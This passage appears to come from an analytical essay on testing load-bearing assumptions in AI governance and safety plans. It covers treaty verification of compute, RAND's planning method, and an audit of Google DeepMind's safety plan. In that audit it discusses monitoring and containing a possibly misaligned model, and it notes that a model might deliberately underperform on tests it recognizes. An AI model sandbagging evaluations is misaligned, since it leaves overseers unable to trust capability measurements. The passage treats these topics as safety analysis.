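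The "no" for data centers applies to what Harack and colleagues want, which is to verify detailed rules while the chips keep running and their owners keep their secrets. Aaron Scher, who worked on both reports, and his colleagues believe their treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately. Governments can switch chips off under the treaty, which is much easier to check, so the two conclusions don't necessarily conflict.

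Assuming the worst about verification gives a stronger result than supposing it solved. A study that supposes perfect tools supports only a conditional conclusion, so its value depends on how likely those tools are. If a study instead shows that a system is 70% likely to work under the worst conditions, and better conditions can only help, then the system is at least 70% likely to work overall, however likely the worst conditions are. In the notation used earlier, if W stands for the worst conditions, P(C|not W) ≥ P(C|W), so P(C) ≥ P(C|W).

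The table's "yes" answers are much more reliable than its "no" answers. If governments can't verify limits on AI weapons under harsh assumptions, they might still be able to under milder ones.

Harack and colleagues are also pessimistic only about the four things they list. They suppose that governments have the political will to build the system and that rivals let each other inspect and continuously monitor the hardware. If either assumption is unlikely to hold, that has to be accounted for separately, as with any other stipulation.

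### New designs for monitoring data centers

The system that Harack and colleagues describe would let inspectors check computations without seeing them. Hardware in the data center produces a short code for each piece of data. The code reveals nothing about the data but can later prove that nobody has changed it. The operator then brings the data to a neutral data center that both governments built and guard together. Software there checks the computation and reports only whether it followed the rules.

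Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a device that would produce such codes for everything entering or leaving a data center. It needs no chip that both governments trust, and they expect a small team of engineers to need a few months to build a demonstration version. Inspectors could check a random sample of the records. If an operator has misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however many records there are. With 320 checks, the chance falls to 27%.

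This is encouraging, but a working inspection system needs more than a device. Someone still has to guard the building, rerun the computations accurately and decide whether the results comply with the rules. Inspectors also can't use the device to check a data center they don't know exists.

False alarms are another problem. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper for MIRI, Cankaya expects inspectors to screen millions of computations a day. If they make a million checks a day and each has a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, they will get about one false alarm a day, while real violations should be rare. Inspectors would soon wreck the agreement if they treated every alarm as cheating, and would deter nobody if they dismissed them all. Cankaya wants governments to agree beforehand on a series of increasingly thorough investigations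 that can separate technical faults from cheating.

Governments could gain experience with verification before they negotiate a treaty. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes using existing export controls to test methods that later agreements would need. Some, such as video inspections of data centers, are already fairly well established, while others, such as audits of the computing power that cloud companies provide to customers, are new.

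### Finding what nobody declared

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and finds that they focus more on monitoring known chips than on finding hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the compute needed for dangerous AI falls. Tracking new chips is easier because only a few companies can make them.

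Governments can find most facilities with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is trying to hide them. A facility of that size draws about 10 megawatts and needs distinctive cooling equipment. In one test, software that examined satellite images recognized every data center above that size and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the 10,000 figure rests on this single public analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better. But they don't think governments could rule out that a state was hiding a facility with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

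Sales records help limit how many chips could be hidden. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving perhaps a million untraced. That is about 5% of the total, compared with the 1.5% forecast in AI 2040 to stay hidden. However, governments would have better information than the public does.

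These limits matter for the Oxford report's most encouraging result, its "yes" for regulating data centers. Harack and colleagues assume that developers can train large models across many small data centers. If so, inspectors have to find the small ones too, and those are the hardest to find. The "yes" is therefore best read as applying only to data centers that inspectors know about. Harack and colleagues leave most of the search for others to satellites and intelligence agencies.

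### If detection is slow or partial

How good a proposal's detection needs to be depends on how long the forbidden project would take. The table shows the probability that investigators discover a project before it finishes, assuming their chance of finding it is the same each year.

| Chance of discovery per year | 3-month project | 1-year project | 5-year project | 10-year project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
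| 10% | 3% | 10% | 41% | 65% |
| 30% | 9% | 30% | 83% | 97% |
| 60% | 20% | 60% | 99% | Over 99% |

The treaty can tolerate fairly slow detection because its other rules make a secret project take longer. Limits on chips keep the project small, and limits on research deprive it of better algorithms. If those rules hold and the project needs ten years, a 30% chance of discovery each year is enough to catch it almost every time. If research continues and the project needs only one year, it will probably finish undiscovered.

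Partial detection can also discourage cheating. Cankaya points out that a government is deterred when the chance of getting caught, multiplied by what it would lose if caught, exceeds what it expects to gain. A 30% chance is enough if the loss is more than about three times the expected gain. But Scher and colleagues want a treaty under which nobody builds superintelligence even once. If five governments try over several decades and investigators have a 90% chance of stopping each one, the chance of stopping all five is only 59%. If detection is no better than that, the treaty's supporters can claim that it would delay superintelligence by years, but not that it would prevent it for as long as alignment might take.

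Governments could also start with steps that require less detection. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the treaty suggests that the United States and China first track their own chips and share limited information, then notify each other of major training runs and test verification methods together before agreeing to binding limits.

Slow detection weakens deterrence by sabotage more, because a state that races openly can use all its chips and may need only months. If its rivals can't tell when a recursion begins, they could base their threats on something easier to see, such as the size of a data center. That would also threaten ordinary AI services, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to protect. With partial detection, they can still argue that the threat of sabotage makes a race riskier and gives governments a reason to accept inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja say that the more stable forms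 of MAIM include verification. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) expresses considerable uncertainty about how stable mutual threats of sabotage would be, but notes that with some changes the arrangement would resemble a global off switch, in which countries closely monitor one another and can stop dangerous work.

The treaty also allows governments to attack a project as a last resort, so the two proposals differ more over what has to happen before an attack than over whether to allow one. Under the treaty, a government accused of cheating has five days to respond, and other members can request an inspection at short notice. A government that relies only on deterrence has to base its decision about whether to attack on whatever its spies have found.

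## How to find and test a load-bearing assumption

Both arms-control proposals depend on detection, and both largely acknowledge this. In other texts, readers have to find the load-bearing assumptions (those whose failure would substantially change the conclusion) themselves. RAND's assumption-based planning is a good place to start because it covers both how to find such assumptions and what to do about them.

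### RAND's five steps

Dewar and colleagues illustrate the method with the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, which was considering a multibillion-dollar platform to extract gas from the offshore Troll field.

| Step | What planners do | Shell's case |
|---|---|---|
| Important assumptions | List the assumptions whose failure would change the plan | Oil and gas prices will stay high |
| Vulnerabilities | Ask what could make each one fail within the period of the plan | Relations with the Soviet Union improve, and Western Europe drops its informal 35% limit on Soviet gas |
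| Signposts | Choose events that would show an assumption becoming more or less likely to fail | Economic reformers gain power in Moscow |
| Shaping actions | Try to prevent the failure, or to cause it if they would welcome it | Develop a cleaner gasoline that can sell at a higher price |
| Hedging actions | Prepare for the failure in case it happens anyway | Cut the platform's cost, and don't buy other oil companies at high prices |

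When oil prices collapsed, Shell could buy reserves at half their price six months earlier. This is one success, picked in hindsight, and Dewar and colleagues concede that nothing done in the short term can prove that a planning method works. They judge theirs by whether planners find it useful, which is a weak test because people can find a method useful without making better decisions.

Planners often struggle with the second step because they try to predict what will happen instead of asking what could. To break this habit, the RAND team asked 16 experts to imagine waking up after 30 years asleep and having to guess the Army's role. Each could first ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world. One question was whether the United Nations had become strong enough to enforce sanctions. With so few questions, people ask only about things that would change their answer, so their questions show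 what a plan depends on. A reader of an AI plan can do the same by imagining waking up in 2031 with ten questions to find out whether the plan still makes sense.

Planners can't take every precaution at once, so Dewar and colleagues give a rule for choosing. A precaution can wait if the signposts will leave enough time to complete it, or if planners can carry it out quickly after the assumption fails. Otherwise, planners should consider starting it now.

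### Asking what happens next

AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025) recommends testing a proposal by writing a plausible story in which it makes the world better. At each point, the writer asks what happens next and whether everyone involved is following their incentives.

Many American strategies, for example, aim to beat China to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI roughly as capable as humans in every area. The essayist Gwern asked what the United States would do after winning. If it had a year before China caught up, it could sabotage Chinese projects, sell China a license, or just enjoy the economic growth. These are very different policies, and the goal of winning the race doesn't determine which one to follow.

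The team found a problem in its own work this way while drafting a scenario in which the United States and China agree to pause before either has a superhuman coder. When the writers reached that point, they realized that a robust agreement would be much harder without verification technology, much of which did not exist. They went back and added a crash program to develop it, "Operation Warp Speed for Verification", which also changed what they wanted governments to do first. The new draft still assumed that the program would succeed in time, but governments can fund a program and find out early if it is failing.

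A reader of the post doubted the question about incentives, because leaders such as Donald Trump sometimes seem to act on ego or whim. The AI Futures Project had allowed for this in a footnote, as long as the writer explains why someone isn't following their incentives. So the question is better for finding places where a plan needs people to act against their interests than for predicting what they will do.

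Small proposals need a gentler test, since they aren't meant to solve everything. For example, laws that make AI companies liable for harm might do little in a story where a company has a possibly misaligned system and a rival two months behind, but more in a story about misuse. AI Futures Project suggests asking how much the writer had to change the most likely story before the proposal made a difference.

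### Checks for a text

Together, the two methods suggest six checks that a reader can apply to almost any argument about AI:

1. Mark every "assuming", "once we have" and "as long as", and every "will" that comes without a reason. Dewar and colleagues add that choices reveal more than aspirations. Nobody plans to build an unsafe model, so "our models will be safe" reveals little. "AI will do most of our safety research" makes sense only if people can trust the AI.
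2. Negate each assumption and see whether the conclusion changes. If it doesn't, ignore that assumption.
3. Estimate the break-even probability, below which the advice is worse than its alternative. A rough figure will often do, because it is usually easier to say whether an assumption is more than 90% likely than to say exactly how likely it is.
4. List the conditions in the body of the text and look for each one in the summary.
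5. Compare the remaining assumptions in pairs. Ask whether one makes the other less likely, and whether a single event could break both.
6. Continue the story past the point where the text stops, and ask what each company or government would want to do next.

### An audit of Google DeepMind's safety plan

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) is unusually easy to audit because it lists its main assumptions and the evidence for them. It sets out Google DeepMind's plan to prevent severe harm from AI that matches or exceeds 99% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. To prevent misuse, the company tests its models for dangerous capabilities and restricts access to them. To prevent harm from misalignment, it plans to train models with "amplified oversight", which means having AI help people judge AI. In case that fails, it would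 also monitor each model and limit what it can access, as a company would with an employee who might be a spy.

Comparing the summary with the body turns up a discrepancy. The extended abstract lists four background assumptions:

- AI won't necessarily stop improving at the human level.
- Powerful AI may arrive by 2030.
- Progress may accelerate as AI takes over research.
- Capabilities won't make large jumps if the inputs to AI development grow gradually.

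In the body of the paper, Shah and colleagues also assume that developers will keep using the current paradigm, in which AI systems learn from ever more compute and data. They mention this paradigm in the abstract but leave it off the list of assumptions, although it may be the most load-bearing of the five. They write that if a new paradigm replaced it, many of their plans would no longer be appropriate. But if the current paradigm stopped producing progress, the plan would fail harmlessly, because most of the dangers would not arrive either. So a reader has to ask both whether an assumption could fail and what would be true instead.

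A reader who marks the conditions will find some that are on neither list. The measures against misuse rely on dangerous capabilities appearing first in the models of a few central developers. The plan also leaves some risks for later, on the grounds that researchers will foresee them "as long as we accelerate safety and security research in parallel".

The rest of this audit examines the assumption about jumps in capability, which Shah and colleagues call approximate continuity. They assume that general capabilities rise fairly smoothly and predictably with compute, data and research effort. This allows progress to speed up over time, because AI could increase research effort very quickly. It also allows some surprises, if they are rare, confined to narrow skills, and not so large that a model goes straight from incapable to reliable.

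To negate the assumption, suppose the next model is far better at nearly everything than its inputs predicted.

| Part of the plan | What happens if capabilities jump |
|---|---|
| Leaving some risks for later, such as those from superintelligence | Fails, because a risk could arrive before anyone has prepared for it |
| Learning from each model how to make the next one safe | Fails at the jump, because experience with weaker models is a poor guide |
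| Preparing safeguards when forecasts show a need for them | Fails, although tests may still find the danger before release |
| Having AI help people judge AI | May fail if the new model is far beyond its judges |
| Monitoring, restricted access and containment | Still help, if they are already strong enough |

Approximate continuity is therefore load-bearing. The evidence that it will hold is fairly good. Large jumps are rare in the history of technology. In one study that Shah and colleagues cite, researchers predicted a model's average error across 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of the model's compute. But in another, predictions of broad benchmark scores were off by up to 20 points when compute rose tenfold. Shah and colleagues found only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to over 90% on a task, such as GPT-3 on a set of math word problems. In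 both of the cases they describe, training compute had also risen about tenfold or more.

They acknowledge that most of the studies hold constant how people use a model, which leaves an important gap in this evidence. If someone outside the company discovers a much better way to use a model that is already public, everyone could suddenly gain abilities that nobody tested for safety.

A good record also can't show that the chance of a jump is very small. If each new model had a 5% chance of a dangerous jump, there would be a 21% chance of seeing none in 30 models. Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit per model, an unexpected jump causes a loss of 200 units, and the precaution would prevent half of that loss. The precaution is worthwhile if each model's chance of a jump is above 1%. Google DeepMind could be right to expect continuity and still have good reason to prepare for a jump.

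The pairwise check suggests that acceleration makes continuity less useful. The two assumptions are consistent, since continuity concerns inputs and acceleration concerns time. But suppose a company tests its models thoroughly every three months. If progress becomes ten times as fast, the models will advance as much between tests as they used to in two and a half years, and the company would have to test every nine days to keep up.

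Shah and colleagues reply that AI would speed up safety work as well, but this requires AI that people can trust to do that work. They point out that their second line of defense, monitoring and containment, is meant to prevent a misaligned model from causing severe harm, and can't make that model do its best to align the next one. If alignment training failed during an acceleration, the company would lose its fastest means of doing safety research when it most needed it.

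A signpost for continuity has to compare capabilities with inputs, because comparing them with dates alone can mislead. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) cites METR's finding that AI's time horizon on software tasks rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That 180-fold increase isn't evidence against continuity if the inputs grew enough to explain it. But a company that estimates its inputs only afterwards could explain almost any jump by saying that its researchers had been unusually productive.

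Google DeepMind could instead record its planned inputs before training a model and predict a range for the model's score on each of 20 varied tests. If each score has a 5% chance of landing above its range, four or more scores above their ranges could count as a warning. If the tests were independent, this would happen by chance for only 1.6% of models. But scores tend to rise together, so the company would have to use past models to choose the right number. A model that recognizes a test might also deliberately do badly, and Dewar and colleagues recommend signposts that are hard to fake, so the company should also watch what its staff and early users manage to do with the model.

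This signpost appears only after the model exists, so only a quick hedge can wait for it. Postponing a release can wait for the warning because the company can do it in a day. Secure containment takes much longer to build, so it has to be ready beforehand and strong enough for a model well beyond the forecast. Every new model should stay inside it until the tests are finished.

A shaping action could also make a jump less likely. The company could increase training compute a hundredfold in four steps of about threefold each, instead of all at once, and test a model after every step. This would help if apparent jumps are smooth growth that researchers measured too rarely, but it would help less if abilities do appear suddenly at some threshold.

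Finally, suppose the warning comes while a rival is two months behind. The company would want to use its new model immediately, and the hedge works only if something makes the company wait. Shah and colleagues say that governance is at least as important as their technical measures, but they leave it out of their plan. Even a technical hedge would therefore depend on another assumption, that the company will act on the warning.

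### Whether such methods improve judgment

Intelligence analysts use a similar method called the key assumptions check, in which they write down and question the assumptions behind their reading of the evidence. It is one of several "structured analytic techniques" that American agencies promoted after their mistakes about Iraqi weapons. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2016) found that the agencies had made little effort to learn whether the techniques work.

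The experiments they cite had mixed results. Structured testing of hypotheses made military analysts much more accurate in one experiment and had little effect in another. A related technique, in which people compare several explanations against the same evidence, reduced bias only among participants with no professional intelligence background. In two experiments by Philip Tetlock, writing scenarios made predictions less accurate. Defenders of scenarios answer that analysts use them to prepare for several futures rather than predict one. This is a fair defense of scenario scrutiny too, if its users don't treat their story as a forecast.

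Artner and colleagues list no experiment on the key assumptions check. In their own review of 63 intelligence products, those that used structured techniques generally considered a wider range of outcomes, but that may only be because more careful analysts are more likely to use them. A dissertation, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, evaluated 12 core techniques using a random sample of more than 2,000 studies. It found moderate to strong evidence for three, which did not include the key assumptions check. The check may still work, but researchers have not confirmed that it does.

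Researchers have more directly tested premortems, in which a team imagines that its plan has already failed and lists the reasons. In *The premortem*, Collins traces a popular claim about the method to a 1989 experiment in which people gave about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined it had certainly happened. The article that popularized premortems reported this as a 30% improvement in identifying the reasons correctly, but the experimenters never assessed the quality of those reasons.

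The most encouraging study that Collins describes did assess quality. Gallop and Bischoff (2016) split 101 experienced program managers and engineers into teams and gave them 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a new fuse to a torpedo. Some teams held a premortem and the others brainstormed. Judges who didn't know which method a team had used found that the premortem teams identified more risks that were both creative and plausible, and proposed better changes to the plan. The premortem teams also identified more of the surprises that had occurred in the real project that the exercise was based on.

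Most other studies measured confidence. In an experiment with 178 students, imagining that a plan for a flu lockdown had failed reduced confidence in it about twice as much as listing pros and cons did. In *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020), 53 students evaluated a plan for a university security breach. Those who imagined failure lost more confidence than those who imagined success or did an unrelated task. In a second experiment, with 43 students, groups did no better than individuals. Lower confidence is an improvement only for people who were overconfident, and these experiments didn't test whether the students' final judgments were more accurate.

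Even justified doubt may not lead to action. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports four studies in which 2,345 people predicted sports results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Premortems made people less confident, but also more likely to blame the failure they imagined on things outside their control, such as bad luck. People who did premortems did no more than the other participants to improve their results. An AI company that held a premortem might list reckless rivals and slow regulators while overlooking its own tests.

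Listing risks could even make people more confident. In *Imagining Threats*, Schneier discusses Magne Jørgensen's paper on software projects, *More Risk Analysis Can Lead to Increased Over-Optimism and Over-Confidence*. One plausible reason is that people feel they have dealt with a risk once they have written it down.

On this evidence, premortems and similar exercises are an easy way to collect possible assumptions, but a long list shouldn't reassure anyone. Researchers could test the six checks by giving people old plans with the names and dates removed. Half would use the checks, and the researchers would count how many of the failed assumptions each group found.

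### What the checks can miss

A detailed story can make its writer too confident. The AI Futures Project warns that people may feel surer of their views after writing a scenario, even if they skipped the parts that confused them. It also mentions the simulation heuristic, people's tendency to judge an event more likely when they can easily imagine it. But each added detail makes the whole story less likely. Writing a second story in which the plan fails may help, although writers will still tend to favor a story they find much easier to imagine.

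Comparing assumptions in pairs also quickly becomes too much work. The 23 assumptions RAND found underlying one Army concept would make 253 pairs. Dewar and colleagues suggest ranking assumptions by importance multiplied by probability of failure, but they warn against shortening the list too early. Army planners, for example, might once have dismissed the disappearance of the Soviet threat in Europe as too unlikely.

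The hardest assumptions to find are the ones everyone takes for granted. Dewar and colleagues think that people outside an organization may be better than insiders at imagining what could change. Scenarios written by other people can help in a similar way. The Government Office for Science offers five for 2030, built from six major uncertainties, and gives no probabilities for them. In one, "Open Frontier", progress slows but capable AI spreads widely. Testing Google DeepMind's plan against that scenario would show even someone focused on sudden jumps in progress how much the measures against misuse depend on a few central developers.

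Two readers who work separately can also estimate how many assumptions they have missed. Suppose one finds 20, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second reader found half of the first reader's assumptions, so 15 is probably about half of the total. That puts the total at about 30, of which the two have found 25. If only 3 appeared on both lists, the estimated total would be about 100, and the readers would have missed most of them. The estimate is usually too low, because readers with similar backgrounds tend to notice and overlook the same assumptions. A second reader who disagrees with the first is therefore a better choice.
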